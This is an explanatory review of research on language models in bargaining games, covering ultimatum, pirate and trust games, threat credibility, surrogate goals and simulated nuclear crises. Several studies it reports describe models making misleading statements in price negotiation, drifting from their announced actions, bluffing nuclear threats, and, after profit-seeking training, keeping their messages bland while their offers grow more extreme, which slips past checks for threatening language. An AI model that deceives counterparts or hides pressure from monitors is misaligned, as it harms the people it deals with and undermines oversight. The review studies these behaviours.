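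Araujo and Uhlig then estimated how much of the best available payoff the proposers lost through their choice of offer. They assumed that an AI responder would accept no less than the model's own average minimum, and that a human responder would accept no less than 25%. When the models played for themselves against another AI, the loss ranged from 8% (GPT-5 mini) to 96% (Llama 3.3 70B). GPT-5 mini's loss rose to 60% when the responder was a person, because its offers to people averaged only about 18%, below the assumed minimum.

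These losses depend heavily on the assumption that the proposer knows the minimum exactly. With a known minimum of 25%, the proposer can keep at most 75%, so an even split gives up a third of that. If people's minimums are instead spread evenly between 0% and 50%, the average is still 25%, but an offer of 25% is accepted only half the time and earns the proposer 37.5% on average. An even split is always accepted and earns 50%, which makes it the best offer available.

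The measure can also give a low score to the textbook solution. GPT-5 mini advised users who faced an AI to offer about 1%. When it took the AI's place, the minimum offer it said it would accept also averaged about 1%. The measure treats any offer even slightly below that average as certain to be rejected, so GPT-5 mini appears to have lost its users 96% of the payoff, even though a responder that wanted only money would have accepted.

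The DeepSeek model told users to offer an AI about 10%, but when it received offers from a person, it demanded between about 13% and 27%, depending on the stake. It would therefore have rejected every offer it recommended. A proposer doesn't have to expect others to behave as it would, but the model might have caught the problem if it had compared its recommended offer with its own minimum as a responder.

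### Responders who gain by rejecting

Experimenters can make a rejection threat credible without relying on resentment by rewarding the responder for rejecting. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (August 2026) gave twelve models a fixed schedule of offers under two sets of rules. Rejection earned the responder nothing under the first set and a guaranteed 40 points under the second. A responder who wants only points should accept every positive offer under the first set and reject everything below 40 under the second.

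One of the twelve models set its threshold at the level the payment implied. Two moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, two moved them in the wrong direction, and three never had a threshold. One of those three accepted every offer under both sets of rules, taking 10 points instead of the guaranteed 40 in all 540 games where it had that choice. Two models made the opposite mistake, rejecting nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where accepting was always the better choice.

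Another model applied a minimum acceptable offer only after the payments changed, and it set that minimum where people usually do instead of at 40. It may have reproduced how people usually play without working out the payments in this game. Choosing between two stated amounts requires no prediction about another player, so these failures are hard to explain as sophisticated play. An aversion to inequality could explain rejecting small offers, but not taking 10 points over 40.

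### Five pirates and a hundred coins

The pirate game extends the ultimatum game to several players. Pirates ranked from 1 (the most senior) downward must divide 100 gold coins. The most senior pirate proposes a division, and everyone votes, including the proposer. If at least half vote yes, the division goes ahead. Otherwise the others throw the proposer overboard and the next pirate proposes. Each pirate wants first to survive, then to get as much gold as possible, and then to see others go overboard.

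With five pirates, backward induction starts from the case where only two remain:

| Pirates left | Pirate 1 | Pirate 2 | Pirate 3 | Pirate 4 | Pirate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | – | – | – | 100 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | – | – | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | – | 99 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 98 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If only pirates 4 and 5 remain, pirate 4's own vote is half the total, so pirate 4 keeps everything. With three left, pirate 3 needs one more vote and buys it from pirate 5, who would otherwise get nothing. With four left, pirate 2 buys pirate 4's vote in the same way. Pirate 1 needs two extra votes and gets them from pirates 3 and 5 for one coin each.

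Pirates 3 and 5 would get nothing under pirate 2's proposal, so they can't credibly threaten to reject an offer of one coin. They can credibly threaten to reject an offer of zero, because a pirate who gets nothing either way prefers to see the proposer thrown overboard.

*Competing Large Language Models in Multi-Agent Gaming Environments* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents GAMA-Bench, a set of eight games that includes the pirate game with ten pirates, all played by copies of the same model. In the solution, the first pirate keeps 96 coins and gives one each to pirates 3, 5, 7 and 9. The score combines the total difference in coins between each proposal and the solution with the share of votes that match an answer key.

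The distance part of the score can reward proposals that get the proposer thrown overboard. In a published game played by GPT-3.5, the first pirate tried to keep all 100 coins. That is only 8 coins away from the solution, but the other nine voted no and threw the pirate overboard. The second tried to keep 99 coins, was only 6 away, and was also thrown overboard. The third kept 50, gave 44 to the last pirate and one to each of the others, and won the vote, although its proposal was 94 away, by far the worst distance of the three. GPT-3.5 scored 80.6 out of 100 for this game.

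The answer key for votes is also wrong about the pirate who would propose next, because it treats accepting two or more coins as correct for every pirate. If the first of ten pirates offers everyone ten coins, the second should vote no since it can expect 96 in the following round, but a model that gives this answer loses credit.

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest average score over five games at 87.9, followed by Qwen-2 72B at 86.1, GPT-4 Turbo at 85.4 and GPT-4o at 84.4. The GPT-3.5 versions scored around 70. Llama 3.1 did better with 8 billion parameters (78.3) than with 405 billion (65.6), though the larger model's scores varied widely from game to game. All these models predate 2025, and even their relative order is doubtful because of how the games were scored.

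Newer models should do much better, but a correct answer to the standard puzzle would be weak evidence of backward induction, because the puzzle is famous and a model could have memorized the ten-pirate solution, which has been in print since 1999. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in simultaneous games. In one of its three regimes, accuracy is perfect on textbook games but drops sharply on newly generated ones.

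A small change to the pirates' voting rule would help detect whether a model is recalling the answer instead of working it out. Suppose a proposal needs more than half the votes. If only pirates 4 and 5 are left, pirate 5 can now vote pirate 4 overboard and take everything. Pirate 4 will therefore accept even zero from pirate 3 to survive, so with three pirates left, pirate 3 keeps all 100 coins. With four left, pirate 2 gives one coin each to pirates 4 and 5 and keeps 98. Pirate 1 must then give one coin to pirate 3 and two to either pirate 4 or pirate 5, and keeps 97. A model that still answers 98 has probably recited the familiar solution.

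A more recent voting experiment, reported in Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, found a surprisingly basic failure. Qwen3-Next-80B played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One requested a plan, another chose a single plan to put to the vote, and all three had to approve it. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. Two of the four plans made everyone better off, so choosing at random would have picked an acceptable plan half the time.

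The proposer managed this in only 6 of 60 games, although it could see all the payoffs and was reminded in the prompt that it needed three yes votes. The voters were predictable. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group stood to lose voted no on all 83 of the others. To find an acceptable plan, the proposer only had to look one step ahead, to a vote in which the threat to reject was clearly credible.

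When Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, the proposer chose an acceptable plan in 31 of 60 games. This suggests that much of its difficulty was in using the other groups' payoffs, although even with this help it did only about as well as chance.

### Promises to repay in the trust game

In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A receiver who wants only money keeps everything, so a sender who reasons backward sends nothing. The receiver's promise to return half is not credible because keeping it would lose the receiver money. A responder's threat to reject an offer in the ultimatum game is empty for the same reason, if the responder wants only money. The argument also applies to repeated play when the players know which round is the last.

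Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models send up to $10 in each of ten rounds. The receiver was a program that always returned 0%, 50% or 100% of the tripled amount. The models knew how many rounds remained and how much the receiver had returned on average, but not that it was a program with a fixed rule. When the prompt told them to maximise profit, they earned these shares of the most they could have made:

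| Model | Receiver returns 0% | Receiver returns 50% | Receiver returns 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 90% | 75% |
| o1-mini | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 83% | 70% |

o1-mini's scores are what a sender gets by keeping its $10 every time, and o3-mini almost always did the same. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes tested the receiver with a small amount and sent more if the receiver returned some of it. Li and colleagues regard this as more sophisticated. It was certainly more profitable here, but o1-mini and o3-mini played the subgame perfect equilibrium for a receiver who wants only money.

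The value of a test depends on the chance that the receiver isn't selfish. A sender who sends $1 in the first round risks losing it. If the receiver returns half, the sender gains 50 cents immediately and can gain $5 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of $45.50. The test makes money on average if the chance of meeting such a receiver is above about 2%. A sender who refuses to take that risk has to be almost certain that the receiver is selfish, and the prompt gave little reason to be.

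A published sample of o1-mini's reasoning also mistakenly treats the ten-round game as a single round. The model's final answer is to send nothing, which is also the answer from full backward induction, so the mistake would not be visible from its choices alone.

The instructions mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When prompted to be helpful, o3-mini earned 92% or more of the maximum against all three receivers. When prompted to seek risk, it sent everything and ended with nothing against the receiver that never repaid. By the second round, it had direct evidence that this receiver was keeping the money.

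### Training a preference without the reasoning

Since a model's preferences are hard to infer, one option is to train in a known preference and observe how the model behaves. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) made two versions of GPT-4o by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on new examples. The selfish version learned from solutions that maximised a player's own payoff. The moral version gave equal weight to that payoff and to what the player would earn if everyone acted the same way.

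Lu and colleagues gave each version 400 worked examples, all from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, and then tested it on new games, including a small ultimatum game. The proposer chooses between an even split, which gives each player 50 points, and an uneven one, such as 85 for the proposer and 15 for the responder. If the responder rejects the uneven split, each player gets 10. The responder always gets more points by accepting, so the selfish version should always accept. The moral version should too, because rejecting gives it fewer points and would also leave everyone worse off if everyone did it.

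| Uneven split (proposer, responder) | People accept | GPT-4o accepts | Selfish version accepts | Moral version accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 65, 35 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| 70, 30 | 96% | 100% | 96% | 66% |
| 75, 25 | 90% | 100% | 24% | 60% |
| 80, 20 | 88% | 96% | 14% | 26% |
| 85, 15 | 81% | 54% | 0% | 2% |

Both versions did worse by their own standards than the model they came from. The selfish version always took 10 points over 15 in the last row, though a player who wants only points would take the 15. It also always proposed an even split, which was a good choice given its stated estimate that the other player had a 31% chance of accepting 85–15. Proposing 85–15 would then earn 0.31 × 85 + 0.69 × 10, or about 33 points, less than the 50 from an even split. But the responder it expected was far more likely to reject that offer than the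 people in the human experiment were.

The selfish version may have learned a pattern of answers along with the preference, or instead of it. It always made the cooperative first move, in all three games and at every payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, this was a mistake given what it expected the other player to do. Lu and colleagues suggest that their training set contained too many examples in which cooperating first was correct.

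By contrast, two small reasoning-trained models, o3-mini and o4-mini, played almost exactly the subgame perfect solution without fine-tuning. They proposed the uneven split about 98% of the time and always accepted it. Ordinary GPT-4o proposed the even split 96% of the time, and describing it as self-interested in the prompt did not make it play selfishly consistently. But o3-mini may differ from GPT-4o in its aims as well as its reasoning, so the comparison does not show which caused the difference in play.

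Someone who saw only the selfish version's choices would conclude that it reasons well and resents unfairness, although its training examples contained no resentment. A responder who dislikes getting less than the proposer, with α anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5, should accept the first three splits in the table and reject the last three, and the selfish version did almost exactly this.

The selfish version's play in other games counts against that conclusion. In the trust game, it gave money back 55% of the time, even though keeping it all would have earned more points. When Lu and colleagues fitted one set of preferences to all three games, they found no sign that the selfish version disliked being behind. They also had to assume that its choices were considerably more random than those of ordinary GPT-4o. Researchers should therefore check a preference inferred from one game against choices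 in another, ideally with payoffs that would make a player with that preference change its move.

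## Threats made in words: bargaining and simulated nuclear crises

In most of the games covered so far, the prompt listed the payoffs, so a player could check whether the threatener would lose by carrying out a threat. Threats in ordinary life don't come with a list of payoffs. A shopkeeper who reads "leave this market or I'll run adverts against you" has to estimate how much the adverts would hurt and how likely the sender is to pay for them.

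Suppose the target of a threat loses *D* by complying, the threatened act would do the target harm *H*, and the threatener would carry it out with probability *q* after a refusal and never after compliance. The target then does better by complying when *qH* is greater than *D*. A threat can fail this test in several ways, and a model that detects one may miss the others.

### Pointless threats and empty ones

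Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, came across one of these failures while testing surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI agent to redirect threats towards something harmless. In their example, Bob has an agent that makes decisions for him, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative adverts about his business unless he leaves the market. Bob could tell his agent in advance to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as just as bad as the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

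This works only if the agent responds to both threats the same way, and if Alice trusts that it will. The researchers therefore built 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, a threat to burn money and a pointless threat. In a pointless threat, the threatened action affects neither the target's original goals nor the surrogate goal. For example, the threatener might say they will spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends a campaign.

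A pointless threat differs from an empty one. If a threat is pointless, the target has no reason to mind whether the threatener carries it out. If it is empty, the target might mind a great deal, but the threatener would prefer not to carry it out. These are some of the ways a threat can fail:

| Kind of threat | Why the target should refuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointless | *H* is zero | "Stop making this product, or I'll stop watering my houseplants" |
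| Too weak | *H* is less than *D* | "Hand over $10,000, or I'll destroy your meal" |
| Impossible to carry out | *q* is zero because the threatener is unable to act | A child threatens to ban a parent from watching television |
| Empty | *q* is low because acting would hurt the threatener | An incumbent threatens a price war that would lose it money |

In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed never to give in to threats, and that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. Either pattern would have undermined the experiment, because a model that responds to every threat the same way will automatically treat burnt money like negative adverts. The researchers therefore added instructions to the prompt saying that giving in is sometimes rational, and that the model should always give in to highly effective threats but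 never to threats that are silly, too weak or not credible.

The first three examples in the table come from that prompt, which lists the child's threat under "empty threats". The only other example under that heading is a delusional person's threat to kill an immortal being. Neither person can carry out their threat. The prompt has no example of someone who, like the incumbent in the entry game, could carry out a threat but would lose by doing so. It does include a competitor who demands a 15% discount and threatens to open a shop nearby and undercut the owner. The prompt's advice is to grant the discount if it is cheap enough and the competitor is capable of following through, but it does not address whether a price war would be profitable.

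The preliminary observations are weak evidence about any particular model, because the researchers give no rates for them and do not name the models. The study's models date from the time of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, so current models may behave quite differently.

It is also unclear why the models gave in. They may have reacted to the form of a threat, a demand followed by "or else", without considering the harm. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest a more charitable explanation. People rarely make pointless threats, so someone who demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread probably has some reason to think the target wants to prevent it. A model that reasoned this way would infer *H* from the fact that the threat was made. This inference is often sensible, but it would make the model easy to exploit.

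Pointless threats test whether a model takes *H* into account but reveal little about how it estimates *q*, because a model could ignore every threat about pizzas and still treat every bluff about adverts as credible.

Refusing every threat is just as hard to interpret. Once Bob has refused, running the adverts would cost Alice $100 and may gain her nothing. If she cares only about money and will never deal with Bob or anyone like him again, her threat is empty and refusing is correct. But a model might also refuse because its training discouraged it from rewarding extortion. The researchers write that it is unclear whether never giving in is a reasonable strategy.

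A test of whether models judge credibility would change only what the threatener stands to gain, as in the two versions of the entry game. For example, the adverts could bring Alice enough new customers to cover their cost in one version and lose her $100 in the other.

In one of the study's scenarios, a crime syndicate threatens to force a resident out of her home, which would cost the syndicate $10,000 and her about $50,000. The prompt says the syndicate has a history of carrying out its threats. This suggests a high *q*, so the resident doesn't have to judge whether evicting her is worth $10,000 to the syndicate.

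### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026) has much more evidence about how models use past conduct to judge threats. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played two-player games as the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models met in six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines between 12 and 20 turns.

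On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal included the model's intended action and a conditional statement about how it would respond to the opponent. The model chose its actual action from a list of 30 options, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each option a value between −95 and 1,000. The action did not have to match the signal, so he could measure the gap between what a model announced and what it did.

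Payne had both sides choose their actions at the same time, because taking turns would have reduced the crises to backward-induction problems. So, unlike in the Escalation Game, there is no subgame perfect solution to grade the models against.

The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". In 77 cases, or 27%, the opponent de-escalated on the next turn. The table sets this beside the other rates that Payne reports:

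| What one side did | Cases | Opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Made a conditional threat (all models) | 285 | 27% |
| Made a conditional threat (GPT-5.2) | 241 | 27% |
| Made a conditional threat (Claude) | 34 | 29% |
| Took any nuclear-level action, including signalling | 268 | 25% |
| Took an action at or above the level of a tactical nuclear strike | 28 | 14% |

The 27% can't show whether threats worked without a figure for how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. Threats may have helped considerably if that figure was 10% of turns, or made matters worse if it was 40%. Neither rate would be surprising, since a player that picked its actions at random would choose a lower one than last time nearly half the time. The rates after nuclear-level actions are no substitute, because many of those actions were themselves threatening and some came with explicit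 threats.

Payne has published the full results, so another researcher could calculate the missing rate, but GPT-5.2 would be a poor choice for this. It made 241 threats in roughly 280 turns, so if it made at most one per turn, only about 40 turns had none. Claude, by contrast, threatened on about 18% of its turns. A fair comparison of turns with and without threats would also have to use turns when the crisis was equally tense, because leaders tend to make threats just after the other side has escalated.

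Claude and GPT-5.2 had similar success rates, but their true rates could still differ substantially. Claude's 29% corresponds to about ten successes in 34 threats, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 46%.

A threat could also fail even if the opponent believed it. Under the simulation's rules, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game. In several scenarios, the models were also told that backing down would bring disaster, such as the loss of their allies. An opponent could therefore reasonably conclude that a threat was credible but that giving way would be worse. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action taken was returning forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

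### Whose actions matched their words?

Payne writes that GPT-5.2 often failed to back up its threats, while Claude's actions stayed closer to its words. But in his overall figures, GPT-5.2's action was within 50 points of its signal 75% of the time, compared with 72% for Claude and 50% for Gemini.

The models differed more in the direction of their mismatches. Claude did more than it had announced on 18% of turns and less on 10%, while GPT-5.2 did more on 10% and less on 15%. Claude was especially likely to exceed its signal once a crisis became serious, doing so in 70% of its actions between 200 and 500 on the scale and in 60% of those above 500.

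Whether a state tends to do more than it threatened or less matters a great deal to someone facing the threat. A state that regularly goes beyond its warnings is unreliable, but its threats are not bluffs. Credibility could be measured directly by how often each model carried out a conditional threat after its opponent crossed the stated line, but Payne does not report that rate.

### Judging a threat by record or by incentive

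The models constantly refer to past conduct in their written assessments. In one open-ended game, GPT-5.2 had bluffed twice about nuclear weapons and repeatedly done less than it signalled. Claude concluded that GPT-5.2's credibility was "shattered", so it escalated. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2. Judging an opponent by its past conduct is sensible when its payoffs are unknown, and entrants in the 1982 reputation models learn about an incumbent in the same way.

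However, the simulation's prompts strongly encouraged the models to judge threats by the opponent's record. Every turn, each model had to assess whether the opponent's signals matched its actions and whether it followed through on conditional threats. A panel listed the opponent's last five signals and actions and marked the mismatches, and serious betrayals stayed in memory longer. The credibility questions did not cover what the opponent would gain or lose by carrying out a threat. The transcripts therefore show that these models can use a record, but not that they would do so unprompted.

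A player's past behavior is a good guide to its next move only as long as the situation stays roughly the same, and a deadline changes the situation. In one game, the two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. Claude noted that GPT-5.2's actions had matched its signals perfectly for five turns and predicted another conventional attack. GPT-5.2, which was behind on turn 15, reasoned that it had no later turn in which to recover, launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

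Claude could have anticipated this from the rules, which both sides knew. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a state, losing is worth −10, and a nuclear strike lowers its payoff by 2 whatever happens. On the last turn, a state that is certain to lose unless it strikes gets −10 by holding back. If a strike would win the game with probability *w*, its expected payoff is 10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) − 2, or 20*w* − 12, so striking is better if *w* is above 10%. Earlier in the game, the state would also have to consider retaliation and its chances of recovering by other means, so its earlier restraint is weak evidence of what it will do at the end.

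On the second-to-last turn of another game, Claude was close to victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude also wrote that desperation might override GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but it gave this possibility too little weight and predicted only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, and the threat gained it enough territory to win.

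Judging a threat by the other side's incentives can also lead to mistakes. In a game where defeat meant the destruction of a state's government, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings because strategic nuclear war would be "economic suicide", without considering what GPT-5.2 would lose if defeated. GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and then chose one. The simulation occasionally escalated nuclear-level actions by accident, and it turned this campaign into all-out nuclear war. Gemini was right that GPT-5.2 would not choose all-out war, but wrong to expect it to stay below the nuclear threshold.

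GPT-5.2 won all three of its deadline games against Claude after losing all three open-ended ones. Six games are too few to measure how well either model judges threats, and the deadline games also had different storylines. An experiment could test whether a model judges threats by an opponent's record or by its incentives. The model would face one opponent that has often bluffed but would now gain by carrying out its threat, and another that has always kept its word but would now lose by doing so. A model that relies on incentives would treat only the first opponent's threat as credible, and one that relies on the record would treat only the second's as credible.

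### Credulity in price bargaining

A seller who says "I can't go below $2" is implicitly threatening to walk away from any lower offer. If the goods are worth only $1 to the seller, the threat is empty, at least in the last round, because selling for $1.50 is better than not selling. The buyer can't easily tell whether the threat is empty, because only the seller knows what the goods are worth to them.

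In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries in May 2026. Buyer and seller exchanged messages and made simultaneous offers for up to six rounds. If the buyer's bid was at least the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint of the two. In some games, one side knew both sides' limits, while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. GPT-5.2 then rated the informed side's honesty and the uninformed side's credulity from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

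Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B each bargained against itself. When only one side was informed, that side's honesty averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, which corresponds to misleading statements more than outright lies. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting, with credulity between 2.2 and 2.7.

Yet the uninformed side did not lose money through this trust. In theory, the informed side should capture most of the gains from trade, but the uninformed side received between 58% and 70% of them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the informed side conceded towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening offers. A model can evidently write as if it believes a claim and still bargain as if it doesn't, so ratings of its messages are a poor measure of whether an empty threat would change how it bargains.

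The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning turned off, to earn as much as possible from bargaining. Its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points when it trained as a seller. In one version, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. The buyer would have done better to walk away even if the seller would never have lowered its price, so its mistake had nothing to do with judging credibility. When a model trained in both roles, its messages stayed bland while its offers became more extreme, so a check for threatening language could miss this kind of pressure.

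### Whether models keep their announcements

Models also differ in how often they do what they announce. In April 2026, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* reported that nine models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios. Model averages ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the experimenters assigned the announcements, and the models might have departed less often from ones they wrote themselves.

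In the repeated games that Shi and colleagues reported in July 2026, the models wrote their own announcements. When all the players in a group were the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 acted against its announcements in 0% to 62% of cases, depending on the game, compared with 15% to 97% for GPT-5.2 and 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick. A model's record in one game is therefore a poor guide to whether it will do what it announces in another.

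The clearest case of apparent credulity comes from the diner's dilemma, in which five players split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 worth and costs $2. Switching to the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the player's share of the bill, so the player always gains $3.80. If everyone orders the expensive dish, each ends up with $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap one. An announcement of "cheap" is therefore not credible from a player who wants only money, and anyone can work this out from the payoffs without knowing the other players' records.

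A Llama player playing with four Claude players earned an average of $0.02 per round, while the Claude players earned $2.62. With four GPT-5.2 players, it earned $0.82 and they earned $2.37. If the other four always ordered the expensive dish, Llama must have ordered the cheap one about half the time with Claude players and about a third of the time with GPT-5.2 players. It would have earned at least $2 per round by always ordering the expensive dish.

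Shi and colleagues attribute these losses to Llama treating the others' announcements as commitments. Its behaviour among copies of itself fits this explanation less well. In those groups, the Llama players nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, even though the others had also announced the expensive dish. Llama's losses may therefore come partly from a general preference for the cooperative dish, as well as from relying on the announcements.

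Claude and GPT-5.2 did better when they played together. Both ordered the expensive dish in every round, but in the first round they usually announced the cheap one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive one, and their average trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale. Their orders and earnings had not changed.
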